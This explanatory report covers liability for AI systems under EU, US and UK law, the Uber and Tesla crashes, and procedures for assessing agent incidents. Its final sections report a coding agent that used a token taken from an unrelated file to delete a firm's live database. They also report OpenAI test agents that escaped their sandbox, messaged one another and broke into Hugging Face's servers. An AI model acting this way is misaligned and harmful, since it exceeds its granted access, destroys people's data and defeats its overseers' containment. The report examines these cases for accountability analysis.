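The AI Act sets rules for companies, and authorities can fine those that break them, but the fines go to the state. A rejected candidate who wants compensation needs another law, such as discrimination law, and the court will apply that law's own conditions for harm, causation and fault.

A breach can still help a claimant, because a court may treat it as evidence of carelessness, and under the new rules on defective products it can lead the court to presume that a product was defective.

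In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove by giving claimants access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on the law of each member state, and only claims about defective products fall under common European rules.

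### "Manufacturer's control" in the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defective products whether or not they were careless. It expressly covers software, and DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* points out that Recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that companies first supply or put into service from that day on, while the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

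Porter's care-home robot, which adapted to residents' preferences and then wrenched Tom's shoulders, is a good test case. Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer could have escaped liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the robot. An obvious argument would be that the robot learned the harmful behaviour after the sale.

The new Directive largely closes off this argument through the idea of *manufacturer's control*. A manufacturer has control over a product in either of these situations:

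- It integrates or supplies a component, including a software update, or modifies the product. It is enough if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so.
- It has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through a third party.

Manufacturer's control differs from controllability in ISO/IEC's sense. A manufacturer that can send a care-home robot an update once a month has manufacturer's control, even if nobody in the home could have stopped the robot's arm. It keeps that control if it neglects to send updates, because being able to send them is enough.

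A manufacturer can keep control of a robot for years after a care home buys it. When a court decides whether the robot was defective, it looks at the moment the robot left the manufacturer's control, which may be long after the sale. The court must also take into account the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning.

The manufacturer also loses the defence that the defect arose later if the cause was within its control and was software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, a connected digital service or a substantial modification. So if the manufacturer could have corrected the robot's software remotely, it can't avoid liability by showing that the robot learned its dangerous behaviour in the care home.

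The third effect concerns a defence that lets a manufacturer escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time is when the manufacturer put the product on the market or while the product was within its control. Courts will probably expect the manufacturer to keep up with research for as long as it can send updates, although the word "or" leaves room for argument. Member states may keep or introduce rules that deny this defence.

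Tom must prove the defect, his injury and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If his claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence such as the robot's logs, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It will also presume a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as seems to have happened here. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Tom need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

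If another company trained the model inside the robot, Tom may be able to claim from that company too, because the Directive covers makers of defective components. If both are liable, he can claim the full sum from either, and no contract can remove this right. The manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the injury.

The care home is liable under the Directive only if it counts as a manufacturer, for instance by substantially modifying the robot outside the original manufacturer's control before putting it into service. Otherwise, national law decides whether the home was negligent. On Porter's account, perhaps nobody deserves blame for Tom's injury if everyone weighed the risk properly, though Tom could still get compensation.

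### Negligence, product liability and agency law in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute on liability for AI, so claimants mostly rely on state law. California's basic rule, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), is that people are responsible for injuries they cause others by failing to take ordinary care. In a negligence case, what a defendant could have done depends on what they controlled. A court would not expect the clerk to redesign the screen, but it might expect the provider to do so if a reasonable provider would have foreseen that clerks could not spot a forgery without seeing the bank account.

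Product liability covers defects in manufacture, design and warnings. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. They usually judge a product as it was at the time of sale, so a provider's power to send updates matters less in the United States than in Europe, although many states impose a duty to warn after the sale. In most states, a buyer cannot use product liability to recover purely financial losses and has to rely on the contract instead.

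Agency law fits AI agents poorly because it defines an agent as a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, the user is in the same legal position as if any other equipment had malfunctioned.

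Some lawyers want to extend vicarious liability to AI agents. Employers bear this liability because they have the right to control how their employees work. By analogy, the wholesale firm would be liable for wrongs its invoice agent commits while paying bills. However, vicarious liability requires that the employee committed a wrong, and it is unclear what it would mean for software to be negligent. A court could compare the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable bookkeeper, but it would then be creating a new rule.

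A Canadian case shows that a court may have little need for these doctrines. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

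### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since prohibited a version of Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue as a defence that the system autonomously caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition on the autonomy defence "narrow but targeted". It creates no new right to sue, and claimants must still prove every element of their case. The Senate committee found no defendant who had won with this defence, so the legislature was acting pre-emptively.

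Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The final version addresses this concern by stating that defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others.

Under AB 316, a provider may not argue that the agent decided by itself to merge the records, but it may argue that it tested hundreds of name changes and that no reasonable provider would have expected this merger. Autonomy seems like an excuse largely because nobody could predict what the system would do. AB 316 still allows defendants to argue that the behavior was unpredictable, but it rightly requires them to connect that argument to their own precautions.

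### The FTC chair on "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. Hennis (2026) reports in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that Ferguson said at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose". Ferguson compared agents to tools, and argued that people do not treat a tool as the problem when it has only followed a command. In cases where companies had described systems as acting beyond human control, according to Ferguson, the audit trails later showed that the systems had been following instructions.

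Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, expects this emphasis to create an informal standard under which companies would need logs of who authorised a task, what the agent was permitted to do, and which limits applied. But these were conference remarks that don't bind courts, and Ferguson said it was too early for new laws.

Ferguson is right that words like "rogue" can hide human decisions, but his comparison with a tool works best when somebody asked for the harm. The invoice agent paid a thief, which nobody had asked for, because the firm had told it to pay invoices that matched an order. An audit trail would show that the agent followed that instruction, but not whether the instruction was careless or whether the provider should have added a check on bank details.

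The tool comparison also leaves it unclear who is responsible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the creators of AI should be liable for what they build. Ferguson's reasoning makes whoever gave the instruction responsible, and Hennis points out that this person often works for the deployer. Two years earlier, Ferguson had objected to an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because the order penalised a developer for what other people might do with its tool.

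Laws that require intent are the hardest to apply. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a missing invoice, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to get it. The main federal hacking law covers people who "intentionally access" a computer without authorisation, but the user did not intend the break-in and the agent is not a person. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly equipped for such cases. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), another law professor, Gabriel Weil, warns that an agent could do what would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His warning is convincing for crimes that require intent, but less so for negligence, which does not require it. The supplier could still argue that the user or the developer should have restricted the agent.

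Members of Congress have made two proposals for assigning liability. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It also covers operators of agents and includes both civil and criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by holding developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes its aim as making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

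### The rules side by side

The table leaves out the two American bills, which are only proposals.

| Rule | Who answers | Relevant kind of control | If nobody can control the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the authorities | Power over the design | Supplying the system is a breach |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system, to the authorities | Power over staff and use | Assigning competent people does not make up for the design |
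| AI Act, Article 25 | Company that rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes a system | Power over its name, design or purpose | The company takes on the provider's problem |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products and components, to injured people | Ability to update or authorise changes, which extends liability past the sale | No defence, and possibly evidence of a defect |
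| US negligence | Anyone who failed to take reasonable care | Precautions that were available | The decision to release or use the system comes under scrutiny |
| US product liability | Sellers of defective products | Power over the product up to the sale | Possibly a defect in design or warnings |
| US vicarious liability | Employers | Right to direct how someone works | Unsettled, since software is not an employee |
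| California's AB 316 | Nobody new; it removes a defence | None; having developed, modified or used the AI is enough | Autonomy is no defence, but unforeseeability may be |
| FTC enforcement | Companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly | Giving the instruction, on Ferguson's view | "It went rogue" is a poor excuse if the logs show an instruction |

### Who would pay in the invoice case

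If the wholesale firm is in the European Union, neither of the new European regimes helps it recover the money it paid on the forged invoices. Paying suppliers is not a high-risk use, so Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act would not apply even after December 2027. The Product Liability Directive compensates only people, not companies, for injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. It does not cover stolen business funds, so a self-employed trader who lost money in the same way would have no claim either.

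The contract between the firm and the provider therefore matters most. If the provider promised that the agent would "verify every invoice", the firm has a good argument that the provider broke its promise. But the contract may limit the provider's liability to a year's fees. Such a clause cannot limit Tom's rights under the Directive, but it will often bind a firm that signed it. Anyone buying an agent with access to a bank account has good reason to negotiate this clause as carefully as the price.

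In California, the firm might also sue the provider for negligence, if the court allows such a claim for a purely financial loss. AB 316 would prevent the provider from blaming the agent. The provider would also have trouble arguing that the theft was unforeseeable, because changing bank details is a well-known trick in invoice fraud. It could still argue that the firm should have required a second signature. If the firm lost $100,000 and the court put 60 per cent of the fault on the firm and 40 per cent on the provider, the firm would recover $40,000.

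A claim against the model developer would be weaker. The developer had no contract with the firm, trained the model for general use and never saw the payments. The firm would have to show that a reasonable developer would have trained the model differently, which is hard to prove from outside. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise considers the remaining gaps in liability especially important for model developers.

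The clerk will probably pay nothing, though public opinion might be harsher than the law. Employers are usually liable to outsiders for what their staff do at work, and many legal systems make it difficult for them to recover the cost of an ordinary mistake from an employee's wages.

Hennis discusses a case that closely resembles the mistaken merger, in which a sales team's agent merges the records of two different customers. The developer is responsible for faulty merge logic, and the deployer for granting access without a review step and for an instruction that nobody had tested. This division of responsibility is sensible, but it does not settle who pays when neither side was negligent. Then, if the contract does not cover the €40,000 loss, the firm bears it.

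### Does tying liability to control reward firms for giving it up?

If control brings liability, a company might try to have less control. Suppose a provider can maintain a channel for safety updates for €50,000 a year, and faults in its product cause €100,000 of harm a year with updates and €300,000 without them.

| Rule | Provider's yearly cost with the channel open | Provider's yearly cost with it closed |
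|---|---|---|
| Liable only while it can send updates | €150,000 | €0 |
| Liable in either case | €150,000 | €300,000 |

If only companies with current control are liable, the provider saves €150,000 by closing the channel, and its customers suffer an extra €200,000 of harm. The objection is therefore correct about that rule, but it fails if the company remains liable for harm it could have prevented by keeping control.

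The AI Act gives the most direct answer because it makes controllability compulsory. A provider cannot avoid Article 14 by selling a high-risk system that nobody can stop, because the article prohibits such systems. Deployers can evade their duties more easily. A company can give a supervisor an impressive title but too much work to oversee the system properly, and an authority may not notice until something goes wrong.

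Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that closes a product's update channel removes only part of its liability. It gives up one form of control, so it is no longer liable for failing to supply later safety updates. But it remains liable for defects that existed before then, generally for ten years after it put the product on the market. A court might also find that a care robot that no one can correct was defective from the start, since people have a right to expect that someone can fix a machine that lifts them out of bed.

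In negligence law, a court can ask whether a company acted reasonably in giving up control of an AI system. A firm that removes a stop button to avoid staffing it makes a claimant's case easier. Companies could more easily avoid vicarious liability by giving up control. They are usually not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors because they do not control how contractors work, which is partly why they use them. Courts have had to create exceptions, for example for especially dangerous work. If courts extended the rules on employees to AI agents, companies would have a reason to describe their agents as contractors.

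AB 316 avoids the problem by not mentioning control. It covers companies that developed, modified or used a system, and a company cannot undo having done so. A company may still benefit from knowing little about the system, because it can argue that it did not foresee the harm, although a court can find that a reasonable company would have learned more. Ferguson's approach has a similar weakness if taken literally. If a manager tells an agent to "sort out the suppliers", the instruction is so vague that almost nothing the agent does will clearly follow from it. Trahan's proposal would be the hardest to evade, because neither ignorance nor care would protect a developer, but it might also make developers pay for harm that only a deployer could have prevented.

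Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center base their scheme on medieval English law on animals. As Farrar describes it, they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether an accountable person or organisation controls them. They class New York's chatbot as a Pomeranian, a low-risk animal whose owner pays for its mistakes. AI that sets priorities in an emergency room is a pit bull, which needs stricter rules but still has an owner. An open-source language model that thousands of people have copied is a fox, which society tolerates. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are wolves, which medieval communities actively eliminated.

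The comparison is useful because it treats the lack of an owner as a reason for stricter measures. Nobody was to blame for medieval wolves, however, while every AI system without an owner once had a developer. If a company builds a dangerous agent and then lets it loose, the law should apply those stricter measures to the agent and also hold the company liable, as it would an owner who deliberately released a pit bull.

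A developer is most likely to give up control of a model by publishing it for anyone to download, because the developer can't recall the copies or force anyone to install an update. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a robot manufacturer builds such a model into its product, the manufacturer is liable for the model's defects as it would be for a faulty motor. But if a hobbyist runs the model at home and it harms a stranger, the stranger may have no manufacturer to sue and would then have to prove that the hobbyist or the developer was at fault.

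## Assigning responsibility when control passes between car and driver

Driving has the most detailed rules on transfer of control. A car may drive itself along a motorway for an hour and then prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over. If it crashes ten seconds later, a court has to decide who was responsible for the driving.

### Driver assistance and self-driving

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, distinguishes driver assistance from automated driving. A driver assistance system helps with tasks such as keeping a safe distance or staying in lane. Even if the system steers and brakes at the same time, the human driver must watch for hazards and remains responsible for operating the car. An automated driving system takes over the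 whole task of driving, though it may do so only for a while or on certain roads. The NTSB warns that brand names such as Tesla's Autopilot, which is driver assistance, can confuse the public about what a car can do.

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that needs someone to watch it in this way therefore does not count as self-driving, however well it drives.

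### Who answers under the Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Act, the government must authorise a car before it may drive itself on British roads. The car must have a feature that can drive it safely and legally without anyone monitoring, in the places and circumstances the authorisation specifies. The authorisation also specifies how people switch the feature on and off.

Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually a company. This entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and it has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard for self-driving. It is named in a public register, so people don't have to work out which of the car's many suppliers to approach after a crash. If the car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the government can order the entity to make a repeat less likely and to compensate people for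 their losses.

The person in the driver's seat becomes the *user-in-charge* while the feature is on. *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the second part of the Act, defines a user-in-charge as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it. A user-in-charge does not commit an offence through the way the car drives, so they are not guilty if it runs a red light. The immunity does not cover their own condition, so they can still be prosecuted for being drunk. They also lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to make the feature work where it is not authorised.

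When the car needs the person to drive, it issues a *transition demand*. This starts a transition period, by the end of which the person should have taken control. The Act does not fix its length in seconds, but requires the government to make rules aimed at ensuring that:

- users can perceive the demand, including users with disabilities
- they have enough time to prepare and take over
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
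- the car gives a further alert when the time is up
- the car copes safely if nobody takes over

Criminal responsibility for the driving then depends on the stage of the handover.

| Stage | What is controlling the car | Can the person be guilty of a driving offence? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature off | The person | Yes, like any driver |
| Feature on, no demand yet | The car | No |
| Transition period running | The car, until the person takes over | No |
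| Period over, person has not taken over | The car | Yes, unless the offence results from the car failing to cope safely |
| Person has taken over | The person | Yes, but with protection for the effects of what the car did earlier |

The protection in the last row keeps a person who takes over from being blamed for the car's earlier mistakes. Suppose the car drifts towards a motorcyclist, and the person grabs the wheel half a second before the collision. They are not guilty if a careful and competent driver couldn't have done better from that moment. They may be guilty if they had five seconds to steer away but used them to finish a text message.

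A user-in-charge who claims immunity has to prove that they had that role and that the transition period had not ended. This will be difficult without the car's data. The Act allows the government to require companies to collect and share it, and users will depend on the government to do so.

Under the Act, if a properly authorised car kills someone while driving itself, the user-in-charge is immune, and the company does not commit a driving offence in their place. The company does commit an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information or withholds information it had to provide, unless it took all reasonable precautions. If accurate and complete information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then kills or seriously injures someone, the maximum sentence is 14 years. Senior managers who connive in the original offence are also guilty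 of it. A company that was careful and honest may face only orders from the regulator. This seems fair, provided that the victim's family still gets compensation. The immunity does not affect compensation because it covers only offences.

Some vehicles will have no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator will have to detect and deal with problems during the journey. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives breakdowns and roadworthiness as examples of the operator's tasks, while the self-driving entity remains responsible for how the vehicle drives.

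Nobody in Britain has this immunity yet. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The transport minister, Lightwood (2026), announced a consultation on a draft on 17 June in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. According to CMS, the consultation proposed ten principles and ran until 9 September, and full implementation should follow in the second half of 2027. A 2018 law already allowed the government to list vehicles as automated, but Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that it had not listed any.

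### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had installed its own automated driving system in the car, a Volvo. In the driver's seat was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an in-car camera.

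| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
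| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because Vasquez has taken the wheel, at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The system detected Herzberg in good time but did not correctly predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions and so lost track of her movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

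Two decisions by Uber then left Vasquez to handle the emergency. The system waited one second before responding to an emergency, without alerting her, to avoid sudden manoeuvres after false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, it would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

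The alert gave Vasquez 0.2 seconds to take over, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and the NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how many people could avoid the harm in time, so it would rate this hazard very differently for an attentive operator than for one who relied on the alert.

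The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It found that she had been streaming a television programme and had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging app on another phone, and that the television programme was only playing on the passenger seat.

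The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, and supervisors rarely checked the videos that could have shown operators using their phones. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law prohibits using its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

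Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. In a letter of 4 March 2019, county attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Polk recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. According to Fortune (2019), Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only" (Newsday, 2023), while the defence argued that putting her in the car alone had made a crash a matter of time.

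Vasquez is the safety driver usually given as the example of a moral crumple zone, but the description only partly fits her. She had working brakes, knew that she had to watch the road and could have put her phone away, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible for not watching. It is much harder to justify treating her inattention as the whole explanation. The NTSB calls long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. After the crash, Uber made three changes that Vasquez could not have made: it restored the second operator, installed a camera that reports inattention immediately, and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

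### Benavides v. Tesla

In another case, a jury did divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that he bent down to look for a dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

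Tesla argued that the driver was to blame. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this strategy had worked before, at the trial of a lawsuit brought by a driver who had been drinking, but Benavides Leon and Angulo had no part in the driving. The judge ruled before the trial that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), it valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla has to pay its share of these sums, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish it and which the jury imposed on Tesla alone. In millions of dollars, that makes

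$$0.33 \times (59 + 70) + 200 = 242.57$$

More than four fifths of this sum is punitive damages, so it is a poor guide to how the jury divided responsibility. The jury assigned most of the responsibility to the driver.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that the car was not defective and that it had given extensive warnings. It also argued that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation it owes, which would reduce them to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports the appeal, listed the case as pending in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia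 also asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the limit.

### A hand on the wheel, a duty to watch, or authority over the design

The British Act, the Tempe prosecution and the Florida jury each connect responsibility to a different kind of control.

Under the Act, "control" means control of the vehicle's motion, and equipment can have it. ISO/IEC, by contrast, holds that an AI system does not control itself. But the Act does not make the equipment responsible. While the car is driving itself, the main responsibility lies with the company that has authority over its design, although nobody there is steering. The person in the driver's seat has no duty to watch the road then, so the Act does not punish them for failing to.

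The criminal case in Tempe depended almost entirely on Vasquez's duty to keep watch. She was not steering and had not designed the system, but Uber was relying on her attention. The NTSB's analysis was also based in large part on authority over design and staffing, which played no part in the eventual conviction.

The Florida jury held both McGee and Tesla responsible, because McGee had a duty to watch the road and Tesla had authority over the design. A civil court can divide fault by percentage, whereas a criminal court has to decide separately whether each defendant is guilty. The different outcomes in the Tesla and Uber cases therefore do not show that Uber was less at fault than Tesla.

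The Act would not have given Vasquez or McGee immunity. Uber's test car needed constant supervision and Autopilot is driver assistance, so neither vehicle would have had an authorised self-driving feature. The Act protects people whose cars can drive safely without them, but not people who must supervise a less capable system, even though they probably have the harder job. The Florida jury's approach is the better model for supervisors.

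### What other AI systems can borrow

A defined handover would work well for many AI agents. Suppose the wholesale firm's invoice agent detects that a supplier has changed its bank account. It could alert the clerk, show both accounts and hold the payment until the clerk accepts the case. The log would record when the clerk took over. If the agent had already paid the wrong account, accepting the case would not make the clerk responsible for that payment, just as a driver who takes the wheel is not responsible for the car's earlier mistakes.

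A time allowance is equally useful if the firm bases it on how long the clerk needs, which could be a day if the supplier's office is closed. If the clerk does not respond in time, the agent should send another alert and keep holding the payment, because paying would treat silence as approval.

Firms can also borrow the idea of naming one responsible company, in a contract or a public register. That company would have to keep the agent fit for its permitted tasks, including after updates. This would be useful where a provider builds on another company's model and each might blame the other. The named company must also be able to change the system, or it would take the blame for failures it could not prevent.

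A handover only helps with problems that the system detects. Uber's system did not detect that it needed help until 1.2 seconds before impact, and an invoice agent may never detect a good forgery. The Act deals with this by authorising only cars that are safe enough to drive without supervision, so that users do not have to watch for hazards the car has missed. If an agent is not reliable enough to work unsupervised, adding a transition demand would not make it fair to expect its user to rely on the alert.

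That condition is hard to test outside driving because most other tasks are less narrow. Regulators can specify roads, speeds and weather, and compare a car with a careful and competent driver. A similar test could work for an agent that only pays invoices. But if an agent can write code, send emails and buy things, nobody can list all the situations it may face, and there is no single human profession to compare it with.

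Cars also have the advantage that they can usually stop safely, although stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. The invoice agent can hold a payment for a day with little harm, but not for a month. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may do more harm by stopping than by finishing. The hospital could fairly expect someone to take over only if the agent's designers had divided the work into steps that it can pause or reverse.

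## Working through two AI agent incidents

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted a small company's live database in a step that nobody at the company could pause or undo. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The companies involved have published long accounts of both incidents, so an assessor can try the whole procedure on them:

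1. Establish what happened, and mark each finding as known, inferred or missing.
2. Draw the boundary of the system.
3. List the control points and their holders.
4. Ask what each holder could see, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to act.
5. Only then apply the theories of responsibility and the law.

A finding is *known* if someone with direct knowledge has stated it and nobody equally well placed disputes it. It is *inferred* if it follows fairly safely from known facts, and *missing* if the assessment needs it but the published accounts don't settle it. A company's admission against its own interest is better evidence than a statement that makes the company look good.

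### PocketOS: the facts

PocketOS makes the software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident from the company's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent from the software company Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where programmers try out changes away from the live system. The agent ran into a login problem, then found a token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data.

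The agent used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway that held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote this about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet say whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, reports that PocketOS has all its data back. An assessor who read only Crane's post would overstate the permanent loss, although the recovery did not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

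Abdelwahab also makes two admissions. Railway immediately carried out deletions ordered by a program, but gave customers who clicked "delete" on its website 48 hours to change their minds. Its process for creating tokens also did not make it obvious how much access each kind gave. Tom's Hardware read the post as a partial acceptance of blame.

### PocketOS: boundary, control points and time

PocketOS apparently relied on the staging environment as a boundary, but the token also worked outside it. If the system is the agent alone, it failed when it issued a command nobody had requested. If the system also includes the token and Railway's service, it had a second fault, because nothing prevented a mistaken command from destroying the live data. The narrower definition of the system draws attention to Cursor and Anthropic, and the wider one to PocketOS and Railway as well.

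| Control point | Holder | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of the token | Railway designed the options; PocketOS created the token | A token meant for web addresses could delete live data | Known |
| Storage of the token | PocketOS | It was in a file that the agent could read | Known |
| Confirmation or delay before deletion | Railway | Neither existed for commands from programs | Known |
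| Approval before the agent runs a command | Cursor built the settings; PocketOS chose them | Nobody has established which settings were on | Missing |
| Backups | Railway, and PocketOS if it kept its own | The usual backups disappeared with the database | Known |
| Off-site copies | Railway | They probably made the recovery possible | Inferred |
| Training the model to ask before deleting things | Anthropic | No evidence on whether better training would have prevented this | Missing |

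Like the bank in the invoice case, Railway held the control point that could have made the mistake harmless.

Nobody can read a command, understand it and stop it in nine seconds, but someone watching may have had a minute or more if Cursor displayed the agent's earlier search for a token. Crane does not say whether anyone was watching. After the deletion, he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If the 48-hour delay had applied to programs too, PocketOS would have had almost two days left to cancel the deletion, and the rental firms might never have heard of the agent's mistake.

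Choosing a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Crane complains that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that customers could get tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and could restrict a token to a particular environment. But these limits control where a token works, not which commands it allows. PocketOS's web addresses presumably belonged to the live system, so a token restricted to that system might still have been able to delete the database. Railway could settle the question by publishing what each kind of token could do in April.

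Crane had the authority to stop the agent and cancel the token, but did not know that the token was dangerous. Railway had the authority to add a delay for everyone, but could not see what the agent was trying to do. A command from an agent looked the same as one from any other program with a valid token.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and presents its answer as a written confession. The agent replied that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had violated every principle it had been given. This reply does not establish why the agent acted as it did, because a language model can write a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it is true. One of the rules the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for keeping track of versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so on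 a literal reading the agent did not break that rule. An assessor should treat the confession as a lead to check against the log.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: the facts

The fullest account of the July incident is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 test tasks, to measure how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to leave one another messages, reached the internet, and from 11 July broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack another company. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

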